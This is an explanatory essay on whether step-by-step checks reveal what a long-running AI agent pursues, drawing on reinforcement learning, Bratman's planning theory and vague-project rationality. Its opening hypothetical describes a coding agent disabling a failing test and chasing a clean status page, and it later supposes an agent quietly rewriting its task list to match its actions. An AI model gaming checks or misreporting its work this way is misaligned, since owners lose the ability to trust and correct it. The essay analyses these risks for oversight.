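# Long aims and single steps: what a goal-directed artificial agent is pursuing

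## What is at issue when a long task is split into single decisions?

A goal-directed artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions to bring about some result, or at least behaves as if it did. Examples include a chess program that plays to win, a warehouse robot with a parcel to deliver and, more recently, a language model that works through a programming job with access to the files. Long jobs consist of many decisions, and the people who build, train and check these systems often look at the decisions one at a time, because a single decision is small enough to score or approve. This raises the question, for both machine learning and the philosophy of action, of whether a person could examine every decision, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still be mistaken about what the system was pursuing.

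Suppose, as an illustration, that the owner of a small software project gives an agent access to everything and one instruction: keep the project in good shape for the next three months. Among the things the agent does are these:

- In the first week it finds an automated test that fails about one time in twenty for no visible reason. The random failures hold up everybody's work, so the agent switches the test off and leaves a note to repair it later.
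- In the fifth week it closes forty bug reports that nobody has touched for a year.
- In the ninth week it puts off replacing an outdated component, because the replacement would break things for several days and a release is due on Friday.

An experienced programmer could defend each of these decisions. The owner's aim, a project that works and that people can go on working on, could explain all three. With the unreliable test out of the way, real failures stand out; with the dead reports gone, somebody will read the live ones; and the release goes out on time. But an agent whose aim was a clean status page, with every test green and few open reports, would have made the same decisions. The difference would show in whether the agent later comes back to the test, and whether it replaces the component after the release or keeps finding good reasons to wait.

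Similar set-ups already exist. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small unattended computer that starts the coding agent Claude Code five times a day to work on eight of his software projects. The agent sorts bug reports, repairs failing builds, updates outside components and writes features he has asked for. It submits its changes as proposals, which he reviews and merges, and the next session continues from there. He checks the work at the level of proposed changes, where the three steps above would look fine. Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, went further by leaving coding agents to develop a shooting game over several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing, with no human intervention.

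This question matters in practice because agents now complete some tasks unaided that would take a person several hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Few people will read every command in such a long task, so it matters how much they can learn from the parts they do check. The hours measure human work, as in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the agent's own running time may be quite different. OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Naam, in *The Most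 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from the company's data, with an adjustment of his own, that its agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

### How the agent works

A language model on its own takes in a text and produces a continuation. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The surrounding software combines the instruction, a record of what has happened so far, and the latest output from the files or tests into one text (*observe*). The model takes in that text and produces its next move, often some reasoning followed by a command (*decide*). The software runs the command (*act*), adds the command and its result to the record (*record*), and starts the loop again.

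A *step* is one decision and the action that follows it. A *run*, called a "trajectory" in technical papers, is the sequence of steps and observations from the start of the task to its end. An *extended aim* is an aim that no single step can achieve and that an agent pursues over many steps.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the software around the model the *harness* and reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The harness matters because, in the plain form of the loop, the model keeps nothing from one round to the next except what is in the text it receives. Anything from the first week that the model needs in the ninth must therefore be in the record or the project's files. Over three months the record can outgrow what the model can take in at once, and the harness then has to summarise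 it or drop parts of it.

A third explanation for a test that stays switched off is that the agent was pursuing a sound project all along, but the note about the test was left out of a summary in week four. Chen and colleagues list failures of this sort as typical of long tasks: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from the goal without any sign of it. They call what is missing *coherence*, which they define as consistency of the actions across steps with a single evolving representation of the goal and of the plan toward it. Coherence is a property of a stretch of activity, so an observer who sees only one step can't tell whether it is present.

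The owner's instruction is also awkward because Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion that somebody can check, and "good shape" specifies neither. It is a *vague aim*, an extended aim that leaves partly open what would count as achieving it. Much ordinary work has aims of this kind. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily verified results, whereas in real workplaces goals may change along the way and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

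### A three-step task in numbers

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores, has a standard vocabulary for this, which a small piece of the software project can introduce. Suppose replacing the outdated component takes three steps: studying the old code, writing the new component, and switching over. The first two take effort and bring no benefit by themselves, so each scores −1. The last scores +10.

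A *state* consists of the parts of the situation at one moment that affect what can happen next, such as old code unread, old code understood, or new component written. An *action* is what the agent does in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *reward* is the number assigned to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run, here −1 − 1 + 10 = 8.

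Engineers usually discount, which means that they multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. The return is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃.

With γ = 0.9 the job is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With γ = 0.3 it is worth −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, so an agent that can earn 0 by doing nothing does better to leave the old component in place. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the lower γ gives the later ones less weight.

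*Value* is the return an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows a given policy. The table leaves out discounting and compares an agent that always finishes with one that drops the job half the time once it has written the new component.

| State | Next step | Reward for the step | Value, agent always finishes | Value, agent drops the job half the time before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
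| Old code unread | Study it | −1 | 8 | 3 |
| Old code understood | Write the new component | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| New component written | Switch over | +10 | 10 | 5 |

A judge who looks only at the immediate reward will turn down the first step, because −1 is less than the 0 for staying idle. A judge who looks at value will approve it. But notice what the value depends on. Studying the old code is the same action in both columns, with the same reward, and it opens a run worth 8 in one and 3 in the other because of what the agent goes on to do two steps later. For an agent that always gives up after the first step, the figure is −1. A number for a single moment can therefore take in the rest of the run, as long as somebody knows the rest or can estimate it. (Trainers often use a relative of value called the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average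 in that state.)

### Three questions that are easy to run together

*Expression.* Can anyone assign scores to steps so that the runs with the highest total are the ones that best serve the aim?

*Inference.* Can an observer who sees the steps work out what the aim is?

*Attribution.* Does the aim belong to the system itself, or only to the people who built it, instructed it or are describing it?

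People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. "We rewarded it for healthy projects, so it wants healthy projects" jumps from expression to attribution. "It acts as though it cares about the project" is an inference, and doesn't by itself establish whose aim it is. These jumps can mislead because the answers don't always agree.

In the three-step task, the scores −1, −1, +10 express the aim of getting the new component in place. A second agent might instead receive its 10 for making the "outdated component" warning disappear from the status page. Unless it has an easier way to remove the warning, it too will study the old code, write the new component and switch over. The scores express each agent's aim, but a person watching the two agents cannot tell which is which.

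Or suppose a woman is writing a history of her town and wants it to be good. If anyone has an aim, she has this one, and a friend who watched her for a month could say what it was. But neither of them could give every sentence a score so that the best book would get the highest total. Whether such scores exist is a separate question, for mathematics. Inference and attribution are easy in this case, but expression of the aim as scores for single sentences is hard.

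An observer can also predict a system's behavior by inferring a goal that should not be attributed to it. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which searches the possible continuations for the best move against a perfect opponent. The other looks up the position in a giant table and plays the move listed there. They play the same games, so an observer who supposes that each is playing to win will predict both equally well. If somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program plays its old moves and loses to almost anyone. The essay treats the claim that a system pursues a goal as a prediction about how it will behave in new circumstances, and by that standard only the minimax program was trying to win.

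A commenter on the essay objected that making the table involved a goal. Another reader agreed that some goal must have guided the choice of those moves from all the possible ones, but added that the goal need not be inside the system. That seems right, and the same applies to the software project. The owner has an aim, and so did whoever trained the model. Whether the agent also has one is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what it means to say that it does. On Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, for instance, we treat a system as though it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do.

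Trainers and evaluators also have their own reason to keep the questions separate. Chen and colleagues find that as tasks get longer, a single pass or fail at the end gives researchers less information, so researchers score individual steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. They also warn that the two sets of scores may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If trainers and evaluators both assume that a green status page means a sound project, an agent that has learned to keep the page green will pass at every step without anyone having measured the project itself.

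### Steps and runs

Underneath all this lie two intuitions, and each is hard to give up.

One reason to split a long task into single decisions is that a run consists only of its steps. A full list of what the agent did in three months would have no separate item called "keeping the project in good shape". The agent loop is one call to the model after another, and an aim that never affected any of those calls would affect nothing. If the agent left the project in a bad state, then some step must have been wrong, or a better step must have been available at some point. Steps are also the only points at which anyone can intervene. And the table of values seems to show that a view from one moment need not be short-sighted, since the values can take the future into account.

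The other intuition is that what an agent is doing at a given step depends on the run the step belongs to. The same command to switch off the test is a postponed repair if the agent comes back to it and a cover-up if it never meant to. Some failures do not seem to happen at any single step. If the agent puts off the new component every week, each time for a decent reason, it has neglected the project by the end, yet the owner may find no day in the record on which it did so.

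Both sides can accept the same facts. Someone who thinks a run is nothing more than its steps can reply that returning to the test is just another step, and that the full list of steps shows the neglect. Someone who starts from the whole run can answer that the list doesn't show which steps belong together or what they were for. They disagree about whether the verdict on the whole run follows from some description of each step that is available when the agent takes it. The verdict clearly doesn't follow from a thin description, such as the command and its immediate reward. It comes closer to following if the description also covers the full record so far, the agent's plans and the odds of everything it might do later, but that description of a "single step" includes most of the run.

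## How can a series of small choices serve one long aim?

When the agent in the software project switches off the unreliable test, an onlooker could accurately describe what it is doing in several ways. It is editing a settings file, disabling a test, and perhaps keeping the project in good shape. Philosophers usually approach such cases through an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man moves his arm up and down on the handle of a pump. By moving his arm he works the pump, and by working the pump he refills the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source, so by refilling the cistern he poisons the people who live there. Suppose he knows this and wants them dead.

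On Anscombe's account, the man is doing one thing, which has four descriptions that come in an order. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* shows this order through repeated "Why?" questions. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. Each answer gives the intention in the action that the previous answer described. An answer can also name something that hasn't happened yet. If he hopes the deaths will bring down a government, that is a further intention with which he pumps, even though the government is still in office.

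It is hard to say when the poisoning takes place. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* retells a version in which the poison builds up slowly and nobody notices its effects until it is too late for a cure, so no single stroke of the pump handle is the poisoning. Anscombe also argues that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning an extra feature that it has at the time. If she is right, looking more closely at one stroke will not reveal a feature that makes it part of a murder.

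She does give a helpful condition. Someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot accept that the other thing won't happen as a result and still act with the same intention. We could apply this to the software agent by telling it that, with the test off, billing errors will reach customers unnoticed. If the agent disabled the test to keep the project healthy, it has to dispute this or change course, but if its aim was a clean status page, it can agree and carry on.

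In the pump example, all four descriptions are true of one movement at one time, whereas the steps of a three-month job lie weeks apart. These steps are connected because the last answer to "Why?" is the same for each. Michael Thompson centred his theory of action on this relation between part and whole in *Life and Action* (2008). Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, illustrates it with a cook who says "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." Thompson calls this a *naive* explanation because it explains one action by another. A *sophisticated* explanation would cite a state of mind instead, as in "I'm breaking those eggs because I want an omelette."

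Thompson thinks the naive kind is basic, whereas most philosophers had treated the sophisticated kind as basic. He connects their preference with a picture of actions as "discrete or atomic or pointlike" units, a phrase that *Life and Action, again* (2009) quotes. If actions are like that, the steps come first and a desire has to connect them from outside. Thompson thinks that making an omelette is already under way when someone breaks the first egg, and that breaking the egg is a phase of it. "She is making an omelette" is true before there is any omelette, and it stays true of that moment even if the phone rings and she never finishes.

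Thompson leaves the word "because" largely unexplained. A cook who is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette may also be humming, and she may burn her hand on the pan. She would not have burned it if she had not been making an omelette, but she isn't burning it because she is making one, in the sense in which she is breaking the eggs. So it isn't enough that two things happen together, or that one would not have happened without the other. This is the whole difficulty with the software agent. It is clearly disabling a test, and somebody's project is clearly under way, but the question is whether it is disabling the test for the sake of the project. Thompson describes the form that the unity of an action takes, but says much less about what an agent must be like inside for its steps to have that unity.

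### Plans that narrow later choices

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, starts from the inside. His subject is the intention for the future, such as the intention to fly home on Sunday, and his question in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is why anybody bothers with such things instead of crossing each bridge on arrival. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and effort, and there is often little of either to spare at the moment of action, so it helps to have settled some matters earlier. People also need to coordinate, both with one another and with their own later activities. (Sergio Tenenbaum, whose views come up in the next section, thinks that rational agents could do without future-directed intentions.)

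When Bratman forms the intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, he hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport. His plan is *partial*, so he still has to work out that step. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost to choose between a taxi and the bus. Because of his earlier intentions, he had a question to settle that he would not otherwise have had, and one of the answers was ruled out before he began weighing the others.

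Plans are *hierarchical*. A traveller takes a taxi to get to the airport and goes to the airport to get home, so he can take the bus instead without changing either aim. A plan that leaves its details open is also easier to fit with other plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch. She can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but she can plan to buy the book, since she may pay by card.

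The third feature is *stability*, and philosophers have disagreed about it most. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" of what seems best given my current beliefs. If those beliefs change, there is no general reason to stand by it. Bratman objects that this ignores the time and effort it takes to reconsider. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might well choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and other plans may by now depend on the theatre, so the gain may not be worth the trouble. It can then be reasonable for him to stick with the theatre, even if he would have chosen the concert had he started from scratch.

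People usually reconsider a plan, or fail to, out of habit rather than calculation. Bratman therefore assesses the habit by its expected long-run effect on how well the person's rational desires are satisfied. If the habit does well by that measure, keeping to the plan on a given occasion was reasonable, even if a fresh look might have led to a better choice. The case for a single step therefore rests partly on how the same habit works out on other occasions, which matters when checking steps one at a time.

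A well-known worry about this is that if I can see that reconsidering now would improve my choice, a good general policy of not reconsidering looks like a poor reason to stick to my plan, and doing so looks like plan-worship. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of that title, compares this worry with the complaint against people who keep a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. (Defenders of "resolute choice", the subject of a later section, go further than Bratman here.) Bratman later added a second reason for sticking to plans, which is that planning is part of how people govern their own lives, and they care about doing so. Millgram replies that an army officer who carries out somebody else's orders also needs coherent plans, and goes wrong in the same way as anyone else when he fails to plan. I find Millgram more convincing here,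 at least for agents that follow instructions.

### IRMA, one pass at a time

Bratman worked with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, to turn his theory into a design for a machine, called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). IRMA is what researchers call a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) system, because it stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its intentions are the plans the agent has adopted. IRMA also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about what tends to achieve what. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI system was PRS, in 1987.

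Imagine IRMA in charge of the software project, with a release planned for Friday and the outdated component due for replacement the week after.

1. The *means-end reasoner* looks for gaps in the adopted plans and proposes ways to fill them. The release needs a summary of changes, so it proposes writing one. It can run at any time, but it must run before a gap puts the plan in danger.
2. The *opportunity analyser* proposes options because something in the world has changed. On Wednesday a new version of the component comes out, and it proposes installing that version at once.
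3. The *compatibility filter* compares each option with the existing plans. Writing the summary passes. Installing the component would break things for several days and so conflicts with the release, and the filter stops it.
4. The *filter override* runs alongside and looks for conditions that the designer has marked as important. An ordinary new version meets none of them, so the agent gives it no more thought. If the old component turned out to expose customers' passwords, the override would put the Friday release up for reconsideration.
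5. *Deliberation* weighs the options that have got through, using beliefs and desires. The result is a new intention, which goes into the plans and affects the next pass.

An override only prompts the agent to deliberate, so the agent may consider the password problem and still release on Friday. The filter and the override exist to save deliberation, so they must use little computation themselves, which means they make mistakes. As Bratman and colleagues remark, if an override triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the deliberation would be pointless, because the agent might as well take the new option straight away.

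"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and *bold* when it carries on. The paper's example is a repair robot, Rosie, which has decided to mend a computer display by replacing the picture tube and has brought a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | Response | Result | Does the response pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
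| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders | Turns it up, which is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders | Repairs it, but loses more time than it gains | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders | Replaces it, as planned | No |
| A spare tube of another kind, slightly worse | Carries on | Fits its own tube | Yes |
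| A spare tube, slightly better, and easy to compare | Carries on | Misses a worthwhile improvement | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would hold up important work | Carries on | Fits the worse tube and saves the time | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie fits a worse tube when a better one is within reach, and it would have chosen the better one if it had stopped to think. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against the design, though a judge who compared only the two tubes would call it an error.

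### Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a test bed for such designs, which they described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves about a grid with obstacles, holes and loose tiles, and earns points by filling holes with tiles. New holes appear and old ones vanish while it works. One of their methods of deliberation estimates the likely value of a hole h as

LV(h) = score(h) / [d(agent, h) + 2·d(h, t₁) + … + 2·d(h, tₙ)],

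where d is distance and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles that the hole needs. The factor of 2 roughly covers the trip out to each tile and back.

Suppose a hole worth 6 points is two squares from the agent and needs two tiles, which lie at distances 1 and 3 from the hole. Its likely value is 6/(2 + 2 + 6) = 0.6. The agent adopts the goal of filling it and sets off. Then a hole worth 9 points appears. In Pollack and Ringuette's version of the override, the agent reconsiders if the new score exceeds the current one by more than a threshold v. With v = 2, it reconsiders, since 9 − 6 = 3.

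The agent looks at distances only now. If the new hole is five squares away and its two tiles lie at distances 4 and 6, its value is 9/(5 + 8 + 12) = 0.36, and the agent goes back to the first hole, having wasted time. It can also overlook a better hole. A hole worth 7, one square away with both tiles right beside it, has a value of 7/(1 + 2 + 2) = 1.4, more than twice that of the current goal. But 7 − 6 is only 1, so the agent never considers it. Lowering v would make the agent consider this hole, but also many that aren't worth considering.

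In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared degrees of commitment in agents acting in a simplified Tileworld. The most cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every time step, the boldest reconsidered only after finishing its plan, and others fell in between. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, but cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

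Pollack later returned to the question in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer Tileworld in which agents also had to watch their fuel and could choose between kinds of goal. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. The difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world, where agents had time to think about everything, or in the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

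Pollack did not find the reversal that Kinny and Georgeff had found in fast worlds. Her filtering mechanism and her environment both differed from theirs, and either difference could explain this. Her scores still support the point about Rosie, because they show that agents that pass up some better options can finish with more points. They are weaker evidence about long, vague aims, because every hole in Tileworld has a known score and it is obvious when an agent has filled one.

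### Task lists in present agents

Builders of language-model agents often have the agent write a plan or task list to a file and reread it later. An agent that works in separate sessions, as Holloran's does, needs some way to carry its aim from one session to the next. A line such as "repair the test after the release" does part of what a stored intention does in IRMA, because it gives a later session a problem to solve that it would not otherwise have.

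The plain agent loop differs from IRMA in how it filters options. In IRMA, separate parts of the program check a new option against the plans and decide whether to reopen them. In the plain agent loop, the task list is more text in the model's input, and a single call to the model has to notice a conflict, judge whether it matters and choose the next command. The model may do all this well, but unless the builder adds a check, nothing prevents it from reopening a settled matter every morning or leaving "repair the test" on the list until the three months are over. A later section considers whether the model also plans internally, beyond what it writes down.

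In an example from Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine but both lists say butter, the man has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made a mistake in his list. An agent's log is like the detective's list because it records what the agent did, while its task list should be like the shopper's and state what the agent plans to do. If the agent quietly rewrites its task list to match what it has done, the list becomes another record of its actions, and the owner can no longer use it to check whether the agent did what it had planned.

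### An objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, disputes two claims it ascribes to Bratman: that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it moves the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. Neither seems to hold in model-based reinforcement learning. The agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what the outcomes are worth. It then plans by simulating sequences of actions in this model and comparing the expected results.

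The evidence comes from two-stage experiments, in which the first choice affects which options are available for the second. When the odds of reaching a given second stage change, or the rewards there change, people who plan by simulation change their first choices too. They seem to evaluate the goal and the route to it together. On this view, planning is just deliberation by simulation, and an intention is at best something that arises alongside it.

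A defender of Bratman can accept much of this. Some reasoning about means does come before the intention, since it would be foolish to decide to fly home without considering whether one can reach the airport. But in Bratman's account people plan in stages, and forming an intention settles one question and raises another. A traveler who has decided to fly, for example, goes on to deliberate about taxis.

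The defender can also argue that simulation takes time, so an agent with a three-month job can't simulate everything it might do every time it acts. It needs a way to decide which futures to simulate and when to stop, and Bratman gives that role to plans. The abstract mentions "options", which in reinforcement learning are bundles of small actions that an agent can choose as a unit. In the usual scheme, an agent follows its chosen option until a stopping condition holds, which looks rather like a modest intention.

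The two-stage experiments show that people look ahead, as both sides expect. To tell the views apart, an experimenter would have to let people settle on a course, then change the situation slightly so that a new simulation would favour a different course, but the gain from switching would be smaller than the effort of running the simulation. Bratman predicts that people will often keep to their original course in this case.

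The objection is strongest when simulation takes little computation. Pollack and Ringuette conceded that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple, and a program that can search a small game again at every move has little use for its earlier plans. Bratman's other reason, coordination, doesn't depend on how much computation deliberation takes. If the owner has promised customers a release on Friday, she needs the agent to commit to Friday, however quickly it could work out a new date.

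## What does a vague aim require at any given moment?

An owner who has promised her customers a release on Friday can say what the agent has to finish by then. An instruction to keep the project in good shape has no such deadline. The agent could leave the unreliable test switched off today without spoiling the project, and the same will probably be true tomorrow. So the aim never seems to require a particular repair at a particular moment, but an agent that makes no repairs will not achieve it.

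Philosophers know this problem mainly from a strange example, the puzzle of the self-torturer, which Warren Quinn published in 1990.

### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), describe a woman who wears an electrical device on her wrist. Its dial has settings from a₀, which is off, to aₙ. Each setting gives a slightly stronger current than the one before. She can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, but the pain grows as she goes up and is unbearable at aₙ. At every setting, she can either stay there and get nothing or turn the dial up by one and get $100,000. She can never turn it back, and the device will stay on her wrist for the rest of her life, or at least for a very long time. She knows all this from the start.

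Her preferences are ordinary ones. She likes more money and less pain, she would not accept any sum for years of agony, and nothing else matters to her here. But look at what follows:

1. a₁ feels the same as a₀ and comes with an extra $100,000, so she prefers a₁ to a₀.
2. The same goes for every pair of neighbours, so she prefers a₂ to a₁, a₃ to a₂, and so on up to aₙ.
3. At aₙ she is in agony and would give back all the money to be at a₀ again, so she prefers a₀ to aₙ.

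If ≻ means "she prefers this to", her preferences are

aₙ ≻ aₙ₋₁ ≻ … ≻ a₁ ≻ a₀ ≻ aₙ.

Her preferences run in a circle. In orthodox rational choice theory, a rational person chooses as if she had given every outcome a number, its *utility*, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. No set of numbers fits this woman, because a₀ would have to score both lower and higher than aₙ. Orthodox theorists therefore have to call her irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that hard to believe, since most of us would also accept a slight pain for a fortune but refuse a life of torment for any sum. Giving up the orthodox theory doesn't solve the puzzle, because someone who accepts circular preferences still has to tell the woman where to stop, and whatever setting he names, she will prefer the next one.

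Quinn wanted steps so small that the self-torturer couldn't tell two neighbouring settings apart even indirectly, by comparing each with a third setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman show that this is impossible. If a₁ and a₂ can't be told apart even indirectly, then whatever feels the same as a₂ also feels the same as a₁. Since a₃ feels the same as a₂, it feels the same as a₁ too. The same reasoning applies at every step up the dial, so agony would feel the same as no pain. But they don't think the puzzle needs such tiny steps, because $100,000 also looks like a good price for a twinge she can barely feel.

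They then imagine a man who wears the same device but forgets each turn of the dial, expects no further offers, and blames his pain on an old injury. He takes the money every time and ends up in agony, and we pity him without thinking him irrational. We do think the woman irrational if she continues to the last setting, although both faced the same pairs of options. The difference is that she knows about the series and he doesn't. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore require any solution to meet a condition they call *Non-Segmentation*. In the series she must stop before the last setting, but if she had only one of the offers, on its own, she could accept it, and perhaps she would have to. Their example is Barry, whose chronic back pain is about as bad as the pain at some setting along the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it worse by an amount he can't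 feel. It would be odd to call him irrational for accepting.

### Writing a book

The solution that Tenenbaum and Raffman propose starts with something more familiar. Suppose you are writing a book. It is vague how good the book has to be, and vague how long you may take over it. They call this a *vague project*, and they list five things that are true of it:

- You need many moments of work to finish it.
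- If you had skipped any one of those moments, you would still have written the book.
- At many of them you would rather do something else, because this bit of work is so unlikely to matter.
- If you had done something else every time you preferred to, there would be no book.
- You would rather work at every single opportunity than not write the book at all. (They admit that they need less than this, as a life of working at every opportunity might be very unpleasant.)

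One Sunday afternoon you are reading the newspaper and consider reading one more article, but you go back to work purely for the sake of the book you are writing. Years later, after finishing it, you realise that you could have read the article and still finished the book. That stretch of work was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing. Yet you don't regret it, and that isn't irrational.

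This doesn't fit the usual idea of a means as something necessary for an end, or at least a necessary part of some set of steps that would achieve it. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore add *general means*, which are actions of a kind that you must perform often enough, although you don't need to perform any particular one. They compare these actions to the atoms in a car engine. The car needs the engine, which is made of atoms, but it would still run if any one of them were missing.

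General means are easy to confuse with a simpler case, in which skipping every earlier option makes the last one compulsory. Suppose you want to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops that sell it. You don't have to stop at any of the first six, but if you skip them all, you have to stop at the seventh. If you don't write enough, there will be no acceptable book, but there is never a moment when, given everything you have skipped so far, you must type or lose it.

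We can therefore look at your work in two ways. On the *momentary view*, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call the "punctate perspective", we ask what you could do at four o'clock and how each option, taken by itself, would serve your ends. On the *extended view*, we ask whether everything you did over those years adds up to writing the book in an acceptable way. The extended view requires only that it does, which is the familiar rule that anyone who pursues an end must take the necessary means. At any single moment, you are permitted to work on the book even if, considering that moment alone, you would prefer the newspaper. You have to use enough of these permissions, but you don't have to use any particular one.

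The permissions have limits. You can't stay at your desk when someone you love is in a burning building. And if you are dying with only a few pages written, you can't spend your last hours typing, because you can no longer pursue the book at all.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that a pattern of activity can be irrational without containing any irrational action. Many theorists assume the opposite without stating it. Tenenbaum and Raffman quote one who does state it, Paul Weirich, who holds that it is rational to swim the English Channel only if starting, carrying on at each moment, and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time. If that were true, anyone who failed at a long project through her own fault would have made a mistake at some particular moment.

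The woman with the dial has two vague projects: a life relatively free of pain and enough money. The first project permits her to refuse the money at any setting. But she fails in the second if she refuses at a₀, and in the first if she never refuses. She is rational if she stops at a setting that is acceptable for both projects, and a range of settings meets that condition. Barry is offered a single injection that isn't part of a series, so his pain-free life isn't at stake in the same way. He therefore has no permission to refuse the $100,000, and he should take it.

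To explain how the woman will know when to stop, Tenenbaum and Raffman point to a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never matters, but most people stop in time without needing a method for picking the second. Something in their psychology makes them stop when they do, and it doesn't have to justify that exact second. Bratman would have the woman choose a setting beforehand and keep to it, but if she planned on a₂₅ and stops at a₂₆, she is $100,000 richer and feels no worse.

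### The cake and the radio

In his book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum expanded this into a general theory of *instrumental* rationality, which concerns how well people pursue their ends, whatever those ends are. Tenenbaum (2023) explains in *Precis of rational powers in action* that decision theorists begin with preferences and end with a choice, both momentary states of mind. His *Extended Theory of Rationality* begins and ends with actions that take time. For example, because I am making a cake, I am making the batter. The only principle he needs is that a rational agent takes sufficient means to her ends. It follows that she doesn't pursue ends she can't achieve together.

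Tenenbaum starts with actions partly because of an uneventful subway ride to work, which he spent staring into space. At each moment he could have marked a student's paper, read, or moved to a slightly better seat. By the decision theorist's standard, he fell short whenever one of these would have been an improvement. Decision theorists reply that nobody can live up to this ideal and that people should use shortcuts. Tenenbaum thinks he had no such ideal to live up to, because he was riding to work and did that perfectly well.

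Baking a cake is more eventful. He turns on the oven, does something else, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a minute and measures the flour. He is baking the whole time, though listening to the radio does nothing for the cake. Tenenbaum calls such an action *gappy*. The aim affects the gaps too, which is why he will tell a friend who rings for help with moving house that he can't come because he is baking. He can't listen to the radio for too long either, or the whipped eggs will turn to mush. But how long is too long? He hasn't settled exactly how good the cake must be or how late it can be ready. His argument from here can be set out in six steps:

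1. There is no exact millisecond at which he could still go back to the kitchen and make an acceptable cake, but after which it would be too late. (Or, if there is one, he has no way of knowing it.)
2. He enjoys the radio, so at each moment he prefers to listen for one more millisecond.
3. If rationality required him to follow that preference every time, he could never bake anything. So he may go against it.
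4. If rationality required him to go back at one particular millisecond, it would require more than the cake does, by step 1. So at each moment he only *may* go back.
5. It isn't irrational to leave a permission unused at a given moment. He can therefore keep listening and be rational at every moment.
6. If he does this all afternoon while still meaning to bake, there will be no cake, and he will have been irrational over the afternoon.

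One thing *supervenes* on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. Suppose a neighbour with the same radio and the same recipe gets back to baking soon enough to make a decent cake. Both of them were rational at every moment, but only the neighbour was rational over the whole afternoon. So rationality over a period doesn't supervene on rationality at each moment within it. This thesis, called *non-supervenience*, conflicts with every "time-slice" theory, on which an agent's rationality depends only on their state of mind at the time.

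Tenenbaum also concludes that even an agent with unlimited brainpower would have to *satisfice*, or settle for what is good enough, though people often excuse this as a short cut for creatures with little time and limited brains. For any acceptable mixture of cake and radio, another millisecond of radio would have been preferable, so no acceptable mixture is best. Comparisons still matter within a single end. If you are building a house and nothing else is at stake, you should use bricks, even if a straw house would do. But people often lack a ranking across their ends. Tenenbaum doubts, for example, that his ends settle whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work.

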